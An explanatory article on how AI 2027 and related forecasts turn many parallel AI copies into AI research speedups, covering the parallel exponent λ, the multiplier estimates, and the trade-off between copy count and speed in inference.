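# Diminishing returns to parallel AI copies in estimates of AI research speedup

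## What does it mean to turn AI copies into research speed?

Diminishing returns to parallel AI copies are the gap between how many AI workers a company adds to its research and how much faster that research then goes. Software is easy to copy, so once an AI can do part of a researcher's job, its owner can run thousands of copies at once. Some forecasters expect those copies to help build a better AI, which then does more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces AI systems that enlarge it again. The speed of this loop depends on how much faster research goes with a given number of copies working at a given speed, which is hard to estimate.

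*AI 2027* is a widely read attempt to put figures on how AI copies turn into research speed. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Scott Alexander (a blogger), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates coding in March 2027 and by December has an AI far better than people at every cognitive task.

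*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement to *AI 2027* that covers those nine months, assumes no increase in the computing power used for training. It estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from each stage to the next, with medians of 4, 19 and 95 years, more than a century in all. It then divides these times by how much AI would speed up the work, which gives a median of about one year. Halving every speedup would double that to about two years. The rapid part of *AI 2027* therefore depends on these speedups more than on anything else.

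### The milestones and the multiplier

The forecast's first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding part of AI research. It implements experiments but need not be good at deciding which ones to run. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said more simply that a company has a superhuman coder if it would be indifferent between its AI and a human workforce with 30 copies of every person, each sped up 30 times.

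An agent is one working unit, which may use several copies (running instances of the model) at once, for example by making many attempts and keeping the best. "30 times as fast" refers to the time an agent takes to finish a task, excluding any wait for an experiment to run.

A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard of speed and numbers for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including research taste (skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them). Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of software progress by 5, a superhuman AI researcher by 25, a superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best humans at AI research) by 250, and artificial superintelligence (vastly better at every cognitive task) by 2,000.

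Each of these figures is an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of software progress without AI help that equal one week with it, given roughly the same computing power. Software progress means improvement in the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI, rather than more or better chips. The authors estimate that it makes up about half of current AI progress, so making software progress five times as fast does not make overall AI progress five times as fast. The baseline is a hypothetical OpenBrain whose staff and chips grew along past trends and whose researchers can use AI only in fixed roles, such as the subject of an experiment.

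The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, unlike the 30 in the milestone definitions, which is one reason the two numbers can differ so much. In the March 2027 chapter of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its new model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. That is nominally the labour of 1.5 million top coders, but in the scenario it speeds up software progress fourfold. *AI 2027* attributes the shortfall to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour.

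### More workers or faster workers

A company can put more workers on a problem at once (parallel labour) or make each worker faster (serial speed). Thirty people at normal speed and one person at 30 times normal speed supply the same number of working hours per day, but their research output can differ a great deal.

Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes one person three days and needs the result of the step before. One person finishes in thirty days. Thirty people finish no sooner unless they can split the work within each step, but one person working 30 times as fast finishes in a day. Thirty people can also do thirty unrelated jobs side by side, but the fast worker can do them one after another in the same time and use what went wrong in earlier ones to do later ones better. So 30 times the speed is worth at least as much as 30 times the workers, and more when steps must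 follow one another. The exception is that thirty different people may have thirty different ideas, though copies of one AI model offer much less of that variety.

This result doesn't hold when researchers have to wait for experiments. If each step in the example instead consists of two days of work and one day of waiting for a training run, a worker 30 times as fast finishes the twenty days of work in sixteen hours but still waits ten days. The project takes nearly eleven days instead of thirty, a speedup of less than 3. Thirty workers at normal speed would also have to wait ten days, even if they divided every task perfectly. Limited computing power causes a similar problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that people sped up 30 times have a thirtieth as much computing power per subjective hour of work, and thirty people who share one person's chips are no better off.

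In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander accepts that limited computing power holds research back. He argues that having the same researchers work faster must still help somewhat, even if adding researchers would not. That seems right, but it leaves open how much it would help.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post about three imaginary companies, is an attempt to get at the amount. All three have the same total computing power, ten million years' use of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. They differ in time and people:

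| Company | Time | Researchers and engineers | Their quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Median at a leading AI company |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Similar to leading AI companies now, after fast hiring |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | World's best |

The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much time and staff slows research tenfold, then an equal gain in both should speed it up at least tenfold, and the post estimates a speedup of about 20 times for AutomatedCorp.

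This challenges anyone who believes that having much less time would cripple a company but having much more would hardly help. It is weak evidence for 20 in particular, because the premise is a guess. The two jumps may also not be symmetric. The post gives the example of a wheat field, where the crop fails with a hundredth of the water but a hundred times the water adds little. It responds that computing power in AI research has already grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, so there is no special reason to think that today's mix of people and chips is at the point where more labour stops helping.

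### The rule N to the power λ

The parallelization penalty is the shortfall between the increase in parallel labour and the increase in progress. Economists commonly express it as an exponent. If a company multiplies its workers by N, its rate of progress is multiplied by N^λ, where λ (lambda) is the parallel exponent. A λ of 1 means there is no penalty, and a λ of 0 means extra workers add nothing.

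If λ = 0.5, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the number of workers. A hundred times as many workers then make progress 10 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times as many. Workers who are each 100 times as fast make progress 100 times as fast, if nothing else holds them up. The exponent doesn't apply to speed because the same people hold the same meetings and duplicate the same work as before, in a hundredth of the time.

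Small differences in λ matter little for a team that grows by half. They matter enormously at the scale of AI copies, as the increase in progress for a few values shows:

| λ | 10 times the workers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

A single λ may not fit the whole range of workforce sizes. The figures in *Slow corporations* roughly match a λ of 0.7 from 800 to 4,000 people, but only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. The rule also implies that, for any λ above zero, adding enough workers can achieve any speed.

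Research can have a λ below 1 because parallel work may be duplicated. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can get twice the goods by doing the same thing twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that research carries no such guarantee, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Duplication is a particular risk with AI copies because their biases are so similar. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

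Large groups also lose time to coordination, because their members must plan work that does not overlap, learn of one another's results and fit the pieces together. Trammell expects AI copies to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks this could bring a large one-time gain.

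Some steps have to wait for others. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone must find, install and test an improvement, probably several times. Training an AI is also partly a chain of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. More chips allow more training runs at once, but they don't shorten the chain.

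The last cause is shared computing power, which fits the rule less well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats labour and research computing power as separate inputs to research effort and applies λ to their combination. In *AI 2027* the workforce grows enormously while the number of chips stays roughly fixed, so returns to adding workers diminish both because the workers crowd each other and because chips are scarce. A λ estimated in a field where laboratories and equipment grew along with the staff would probably understate that loss.

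### Crowding is not the same as harder ideas

Research can also slow down because the easy discoveries come first. This effect doesn't depend on how many people work at once. Even a team of constant size whose members never get in each other's way will find each new improvement harder than the last.

An equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) keeps the two effects apart:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

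A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much each researcher's productivity falls as the number of researchers rises, and β determines how much it falls as technology advances. For example, if S doubled today, λ would determine how far this month's progress fell short of doubling, while β would determine how much progress gradually slowed if S stayed constant for ten years.

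The progress multiplier compares a company with AI to a company without it at the same moment, when both face the same remaining problems. The growing difficulty of those problems therefore belongs in the human-only estimates of 4, 19 and 95 years, and the multiplier can stay high even as progress slows to a stop. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but if human research would have reached its limits after five to ten halvings, the AIs would reach them too, within 18 to 37 days.

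Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had confused the two effects in a companion model, which forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. They had assumed that an AI that doubled researchers' productivity would also double the earlier pace of software progress. He said this was wrong because researchers will have already used up some of the easier improvements by the time such an AI exists. He does not think the error affects the method of the takeoff forecast, where the human-only years and the multiplier refer to the same stage.

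Historical data do not clearly separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find, since the number of researchers grew while technology advanced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a β of 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming λ is 1, and uses 2.4 with λ at 0.75. Attributing more of the past slowdown to crowding leaves less to attribute to harder ideas. The split matters for forecasts about AI copies because crowding would reduce the speedup from the first day that 50,000 agents start work, while harder ideas would reduce it only as discoveries accumulate. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same fixed period, and recording the point at which additional agents mostly repeat what the others have done. One such problem is making the training of NanoGPT, a small language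 model, more efficient.

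## How does AI 2027 turn 30 times the workers into a research speedup?

Superhuman AI researchers would give the company 900 times as much research labour, from 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their speedup of 25 for this milestone by comparing three estimates. Multiplying a list of component gains gave 417 (their Method 1). A chain of hypothetical changes to the company gave 26 (Method 2), and interviews with employees of AI companies gave 24 after some adjustment (Method 3). The figure of 417 felt too high to them, so they relied on the other two methods.

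The chain is the most useful of these for the parallelization penalty, because it gives the number of workers a factor of its own. It starts with the company's human staff and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Factor (90% interval) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | 53 |
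| The workers are much less varied | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 |

The running total uses 0.49 for the loss of variety. This is the geometric midpoint of the 0.25 to 0.95 range (√(0.25 × 0.95)), which suits factors that are multiplied together.

### Thirty times the speed

The first change replaces each researcher and engineer with a digital copy that does every task 30 times as fast. Each copy then has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of its own work, so Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much such a shortage would slow researchers down.

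AI 2027 uses two informal polls about how a tenfold change in computing power would affect research speed. In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power. About 26% chose less than 20% faster and 37% chose more than twice as fast, so the median is between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. In a Slack poll of AI safety researchers, the median of six answers was 1.18 times as fast with ten times the computing power and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Answers for a tenth of the computing power ranged from 0.2 to 1. Two of the six answers came from one person, who gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work.

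Kokotajlo and Lifland describe these polls as better than nothing. They suspected that the Slack group's work needed less computing power than the Twitter respondents' work, which may itself need less than research at a leading AI company. They therefore lowered the key number in this step from 0.6 to 0.4. The 0.4 is a guess informed by the polls, and nobody at a leading company supplied it.

They then extended the guess from a tenth to a thirtieth with a power law. If every tenfold cut in computing power multiplies the pace by 0.4, a thirtyfold cut multiplies it by

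0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 = 0.26

Kokotajlo and Lifland write this formula but give its result as 0.22, which makes the speedup 30 × 0.22 = 6.6, and they round this to 7. The correct result is 7.7. This error matters much less than the choice of 0.4. The same formula gives a speedup of 14 if a tenfold cut leaves researchers at 0.6 of their pace, as in the Slack median, and just under 3 if it leaves them at 0.2, the lowest answer. The forecast gives no uncertainty interval for the 7.

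The power law may overestimate how fast researchers would work with a thirtieth of the computing power. If it held, people who slow to 0.6 of their pace with a tenth of the computing power should work about 1.7 times as fast with ten times as much, but the Slack respondents expected only 1.18 times. Their answers imply that computing power matters more the less of it a researcher has. If so, going from a tenth to a thirtieth would slow researchers more than the power law predicts.

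However, AIs don't sleep or eat, so an AI that finishes tasks 30 times as fast as a person arguably does 60 or 100 times as much in a week. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10, which would raise the final 26 to about 37. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, because extra hours are less valuable than faster thinking and because the polls asked only about a tenfold cut. Both were willing to extrapolate from the polls to a factor of 30, but not to 100.

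### Thirty times the workers

Next, the company gets 30 times as many of these fast workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that computing power for experiments is the bottleneck by this point, so they asked what additional workers could do to relieve it. They came up with four things:

- Watch experiments as they run, debate what they mean, and stop each one as soon as starting the next seems more valuable.
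- Put 30 times as much thought into the design of each experiment, so that it has no bugs, tests the right hypothesis and rules out other explanations.
- Analyse the results more carefully before deciding what to run next.
- Pursue research that needs no costly experiments, such as machine-learning theory, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and methods for evaluating models.

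AI 2027 estimates that everything on this list would together speed up progress by a further factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. The factor of 3 is a judgment rather than the result of a calculation.

The list makes it plausible that returns diminish quickly. Watching, designing and analysing experiments all help researchers learn more from a fixed number of them, but that gain is limited. Once an experiment has no bugs and stops at the right moment, another hundred workers can't improve it in either respect. More workers can still contribute to theory, but only some AI progress comes from work that needs few experiments.

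The forecast doesn't state a value for the parallel exponent λ, but the factor of 3 implies one. If 30^λ = 3, then λ = log 3 / log 30, or about 0.32. The ends of the interval imply 0.12 and 0.53. Doubling the pace of progress takes more than 300 times the workers if λ is 0.12, nearly 9 times if it is 0.32, and fewer than 4 times if it is 0.53.

This λ applies to workers who already run at 30 times human speed on a fixed supply of chips, so it includes the effect of scarce computing power as well as crowding. We can roughly separate the two by supposing that extra workers are as good as extra speed. With 900 times the labour, each hour of work has a nine-hundredth of the usual computing power, and the authors' power law then gives a total speedup of 60. The extra workers and the extra speed would each contribute a factor of 7.7. In the forecast, the extra workers contribute only a factor of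 3, which allows for a sizeable loss from crowding on top of the shortage of chips. The 60 is only a reference point, though, because the authors were not willing to extrapolate from their polls to anywhere near a nine-hundredth of the usual computing power.

### Better researchers who are all alike

The workers so far are copies of the existing staff, some of whom are much better than others, whereas superhuman AI researchers all match the best. To estimate how much this would speed up research, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a 4-times speedup. The median answer was 6.25 times.

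A real company already has some of its best people, so it would gain less than a factor of 6.25. AI 2027 assumes that moving from the actual staff to an all-best staff gives half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

That may be too much for a company short of computing power. Part of the 6.25 comes from better engineering, and this company already has abundant engineering labour. When the same respondents considered only research taste, their median was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 3.25 for the later jump to a superintelligent AI researcher, because they think non-engineering work may be the main bottleneck once AIs do all the research. If the same reasoning applies one milestone earlier, the quality factor is the square root of 3.25, or 1.8, and the total falls from 26 to about 18.

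The last change is a loss of variety, since the AIs will mostly be copies of one model, while human researchers have different blind spots and can catch one another's mistakes. The authors "wildly guess" that this multiplies the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95 (their summary table gives the lower figure as 0.25, which matches their total slightly better).

This loss comes from replacing varied people with one model, so it would occur even if the company replaced each person with a single copy. But a company that gets its 30-fold workforce by copying can't avoid it. Multiplying the two factors gives 3 × 0.49, or about 1.5. At the low end of the diversity range, the result is 0.75, so thirty times as many workers with the same speed and average quality would make less progress than the original varied staff.

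Using 900 times the labour gives a speedup of 21 before any change in quality or diversity, and about 10 with the loss of diversity alone. The workers are also better researchers, which raises the total speedup to 26. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the total.

### The list of components and the interviews

The figure of 417 came from a list of ways superhuman AI researchers could help beyond what superhuman coders already do. Three have a factor of 1.5 to 3 each: moving resources more freely between projects, catching flaws in experiments and stopping them early, and running smaller experiments. More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Better research taste appears twice, with a factor of 2 to 8 because there are so many researchers to consult and 1.5 to 5 because each is better. Blind spots from lack of diversity multiply the result by 0.3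 to 1. The geometric midpoints of these ranges multiply to about 74, and this speedup comes on top of the superhuman coder's speedup of 5.

The interviews appear in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 its authors spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked each to imagine that the company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power for research would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have additional chips to run the copies. The interviewees then estimated how quickly AI would make various amounts of progress:

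| Interviewee | Progress at the normal pace, and time with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

Most interviewees thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Another doubted that more researchers would mean proportionally more projects, since work might be hard to divide among them and they might create work for each other, such as reviewing each other's code. This person compared it to real organisations where projects slow down as they gain engineers, which would mean a λ below zero.

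Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a log-mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of about 5. Because there were so few interviewees, this average depends heavily on the one who answered 20. Averaging each person's answers, then averaging across people, gives 5.1 with that person and 3.6 without them. Forethought also warns that the interviewees came from its authors' professional networks and best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade.

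The interviewees estimated the speed of all AI progress, about half of which comes from more computing power for training, which the copies were assumed not to affect. Kokotajlo and Lifland then double the 5 to get the speedup in software progress alone. (If exactly half of progress comes from software, the figure should be 9 instead of 10, because software at 9 times its normal pace and computing power at its normal pace average to 5.) The interviewees also imagined copies of ordinary colleagues, so the forecast multiplies by the same 2.5 as before to make every copy as good as the best. The result is a 24-fold speedup, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

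### Does the agreement between 26 and 24 mean much?

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the chain and the interviews gave such similar answers, and they cite the similarity in support of 25. But the two estimates are within a tenth of each other mostly because of the adjustments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

Both estimates include the factor of 2.5 for quality, which comes from the same eight people. If the factor should be 1.8, both totals would fall and still agree, so their agreement isn't evidence for the 2.5 or for anything that depends on it.

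Without the 2.5, the two methods address nearly the same hypothetical, in which a company has 30 copies of each existing employee, working at 30 times the speed. The chain gives a speedup in software progress of 21 for this company, and the interviews give about 10. The final estimates are close only because AI 2027 reduces the chain's figure, but not the interview figure, to account for lost diversity. However, the interviewees imagined copies of every colleague, who would be as varied as the present staff, so the interview figure needs the same reduction to describe copies of a single model. This reduction would lower 24 to about 12.

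The estimates are also not fully independent in their framing. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their milestone resembles the scenario in the interviews, and Forethought thanks Lifland for feedback on its report. The intervals are wide, at 8 to 139 and 5 to 112, so the midpoints could easily have been much further apart with methods just as good.

The interviews still give some support to the rough size of the penalty. Five people who had worked at leading companies considered 900 times the labour, and none expected AI progress to go more than 20 times as fast. If the forecast's penalty is wrong, their answers suggest that it is more likely to be too small than too large.

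### How coding 100 times as fast becomes research 5 times as fast

The superhuman coder's speedup of 5 comes from another list of components. Kokotajlo and Lifland start by describing ordinary research at an AI company. Most of the computing power goes to one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week and debugs its code on tiny runs in between.

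Superhuman coders would shrink the time spent writing code to almost nothing. AI 2027 supposes that they speed up coding as a whole about 100 times. Their speed alone accounts for a factor of 30, so their number and quality (all of them match the best human coder, not the average one) together contribute only a factor of about 3.3. Even if all of that factor came from the number of coders, λ for coding would be just 0.35.

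People must still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and faster coding does little to speed these up. The authors estimate the overall gain from what a research team could do differently if code were nearly free:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
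| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity among the coders | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest gain comes from finishing the most important projects first instead of running many at once. Suppose the best team has 20% of the chips available for experiments. Giving it all of them today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle, or do something unimportant, while the team wrote its next experiment. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished, so the team could go about 5 times as fast.

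The other gains are simpler. Teams could favour research that needs little computing power, such as building complicated scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps). Coders could check every experiment for bugs before it starts and monitor it overnight, when failed runs now often go unnoticed. They could also write experiments that test more variables at once.

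These factors combine to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, though Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider. They settled on 5. The list leaves out any help the coders would give with choosing experiments, which suggests a higher number, but a longer version of the same list gives 417, which is implausible and suggests a lower one.

AI 2027 would have reached 5.8 from the same list if it had assumed that coding went 50 or 500 times as fast instead of 100, because that number isn't used in the multiplication. The estimate is a judgment about what very fast coding makes possible, so it can't show how much progress would change with more or fewer coders. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that his group's later model, which does calculate this, gives a speedup of roughly 15 for unlimited coding labour.

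Multiplying a list of separate gains also tends to produce a total that is too high. The interviewees estimated separate gains from bug-free experiments, better design, smaller scale and better use of resources, as well as the overall speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that the separate gains multiplied to a log-mean of 14, compared with 5 for the overall estimates. For the interviewee who expected a 20-fold speedup overall, the midpoints of the separate estimates multiply to nearly 3,000. One reason is that most of these gains applied only to the experimental part of a project. Another is that the gains overlap, since a company that catches a bug before an experiment starts can't also save time by stopping that experiment early. If the coder estimate of 5.8 is too high in the same proportion, the corrected figure is about 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland had no direct survey about superhuman coders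 to check it against.

### The penalty in the scenario

The scenario itself gives a fourfold speedup in March 2027, slightly below the forecast's fivefold. The AI Futures Project attributes the fourfold figure to both bottlenecks and diminishing returns. By June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies and 25% for experiments. Software progress is 10 times as fast, but overall progress is only about 5 times as fast because the supply of chips still grows at its normal rate.

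In September the company has 300,000 copies of a new model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Software progress is also about 50 times as fast. AI 2027 now attributes the limit on progress to a severe shortage of computing power for experiments and doesn't mention diminishing returns to labour. Because the speedup is about equal to the copies' thinking speed, the benefits of their number and ability only make up for what the company loses to the shortage.

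The number of copies grows by half between March and September, which would speed up progress by about 14% with a λ of 0.32. Nearly all of the rise in the speedup from 4 to 50 therefore has to come from AIs that think faster and, above all, from AIs that can choose experiments as well as code them.

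## How fast would each copy work, and what does speed cost in numbers?

The number of copies and their speed depend on the same supply of chips. A company can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones, and the parallel exponent λ determines which choice produces more research.

### Why the same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip loads the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and then calculates with them. If the chip runs only one copy, loading takes far longer than calculating. Operators therefore run copies in batches, loading the parameters once to produce the next token for every copy in the batch.

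Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with the simplest case, a model on a single chip that handles only short texts. The time per token is the larger of these two:

- loading time = size of the parameters in bytes / memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads its memory)
- calculating time = 2 × number of parameters × copies in the batch / operations per second

Extra copies in a batch don't slow the others down until calculating takes as long as loading the model's parameters. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope* (2026), Pope, who runs a chip start-up in which Patel has invested, puts that point at roughly 300 copies on most chips, or 2,000 to 3,000 for a model that uses only an eighth of its parameters for each token. He says that a token can cost a thousand times as much without batching. A token typically takes 20 milliseconds, so each copy produces 50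 tokens a second.

Long tasks make large batches slower. For every token a copy writes, the chip has to load the model's parameters and that copy's working memory of the text it has read and written so far. Copies in a batch can share one load of the parameters, but each working memory has to be loaded separately. A smaller batch therefore runs faster, but fewer copies share each load of the parameters.

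The other way to gain speed is to split the model across several chips, each of which loads only its own part. The chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time however short the message. This delay gives every model a top speed, regardless of how much an operator spends. Without it, an operator could keep multiplying the number of chips per instance by eight, each time making the instance four times as fast at twice the cost per token.

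Erdil's simplified formula gives a top speed of about 235 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, using 26 H100s. That is about ten times the speed a single H100 would reach if it could hold the model, at 2.6 times the cost per token. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 ran Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, at about 150 tokens a second.

Better chips raise the top speed only slowly. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of Erdil's work there, speed rises with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth about doubles the speed. Speed also falls with roughly the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

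### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

In *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) applies this trade-off to a chip that he expects a leading AI company to have in 2027. The chip has 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. He supposes that the company uses 1,000 of these chips to run a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes.

At the slow extreme, each chip holds the whole model and the working memories of 440 copies. It loads 16 terabytes per token at 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. At the fast extreme, ten chips share one model and run only ten copies. They load 5.3 terabytes per token with ten times the bandwidth, so each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second.

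| Setting for 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow extreme | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Dean's projection for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Fast extreme | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fast extreme gives 30 times the speed for about a fifteenth of the total output. If copies never had to wait for experiments, the pace of research would be proportional to speed × copies^λ, so the fast extreme would produce 30 / 440^λ times as much research as the slow one. The two are equal when

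λ = ln 30 / ln 440 ≈ 0.56

The fast extreme produces more research than the slow extreme when λ is below this break-even exponent, and less when λ is above it. AI 2027's factor of 3 for extra workers implies a λ of 0.32, at which the fast extreme produces about four times as much as the slow one. At a λ of 0.75, it produces less than a third as much.

A company can also choose a setting between these extremes. Dean's projection for early 2027, the middle row of the table, is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. This is five times as fast as the slow extreme, with 87% of the slow extreme's total output. Little output is lost because splitting a model across chips wastes little capacity while batches stay large, provided the chips communicate without delay. The middle setting beats both extremes for any λ between 0.41 and 0.92.

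Waiting for experiments makes speed less valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 30 times the speed makes research only 7 times as fast, and 440 times as many copies with a λ of 0.32 also make it about 7 times as fast. On AI 2027's figures, the two extremes therefore speed up research by about the same amount. If the value of speed follows a power law, the middle setting produces 40% to 50% more research than either extreme.

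This supports Dean's assumption, which he speculates "naively", that the company would value copies and speed about equally through 2027. He projects that between the first and last quarters of that year, the number of copies will rise from 300,000 to 600,000 and their speed from 230 to 430 tokens a second, as the company gets more chips and the model shrinks to 2 trillion parameters. He expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028, because additional copies will help less and less and new hardware will be in wide use by then.

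The trade-off is less certain than the table suggests, because Dean assumes that the ten chips in the fast setting communicate without delay. He is relatively confident that communication wouldn't change his results much, but Erdil's formula suggests that it would. Dean's model has 250 layers, and at the network delays Erdil assumes, ten chips would spend about 4.3 milliseconds per token exchanging results and only 0.7 milliseconds loading. Each copy would then produce about 200 tokens a second instead of 1,350, and the break-even exponent for the two extremes would fall to about 0.24. The formula's top speed for this model is about 270 tokens a second, so even the projected 230 would be close to the limit.

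Faster links between chips, a model with fewer layers, or speculative decoding would raise that limit. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI reports that this can double the speed at the same cost.

Longer tasks change the trade-off in the other direction. Dean assumes each copy has an average of 20,000 tokens in its working memory. With 200,000 tokens, a chip would fit 44 copies instead of 440. Under his other assumptions, the fast extreme would then give 21 times the speed with a forty-fourth of the copies, and the break-even exponent would rise to 0.81. There is therefore more reason to run agents fast when they work for a long time on large bodies of code.

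### From 200,000 copies to 50,000 agents

In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the company to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second each, or 80 million tokens a second in total, compared with 69 million in Dean's projection. Dean treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at about 10 words, or roughly 13 tokens, a second. By that standard, 400 tokens a second is about 30 times human speed.

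These 200,000 copies make up the scenario's 50,000 agents, an average of four copies per agent. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't derive this number. Grouping the copies is probably meant to turn fast thinking into work that is both fast and good.

A footnote to *AI 2027* gives a different ratio, in which each superhuman coder uses the equivalent of about eight copies, some of which may be smaller or specialised models that handle subtasks. The same 200,000 copies would then make only 25,000 agents. With a λ of 0.32, halving the number of agents slows research by about 20%. Halving their speed would slow it by about a third, even after allowing for experiments, so an error in the 30x speed matters more than an error in the four copies per agent.

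The ratio can also vary by task. In the scenario, the AI allocates computing power to each task based on its importance and difficulty. It gives top-priority tasks to agents that use many copies in parallel. These agents take a lot of computing power to run but still work much faster than people.

### What speed costs now

Several companies already sell speed. Patel mentions fast modes for coding assistants that cost 6 times as much per token and run 2.5 times as fast, and Pope attributes the higher price mainly to smaller batches. At that price and speed, each copy costs 15 times as much per hour, so the same budget buys a fifteenth as many copies. The fast mode therefore produces more research only if λ is below ln 2.5 / ln 15, or about 0.34.

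*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment that measured cost instead of price. Zhuang and colleagues ran medical language models on Nvidia A800 chips and found that the cost per token fell 2.6-fold when they increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48. If cost is proportional to time on the chips, each request ran about 2.3 times as fast with 8 simultaneous requests as with 48. The break-even exponent for this trade between speed and number of copies is 0.47.

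| Trade | Gain in speed | Reduction in copies | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's slow extreme to his early 2027 projection | 5.1 times | 5.9 times | 0.92 |
| His projection to his fast extreme | 5.9 times | 75 times | 0.41 |
| 48 simultaneous requests to 8 | 2.3 times | 6 times | 0.47 |
| Standard mode to fast mode, at 2026 prices | 2.5 times | 15 times | 0.34 |

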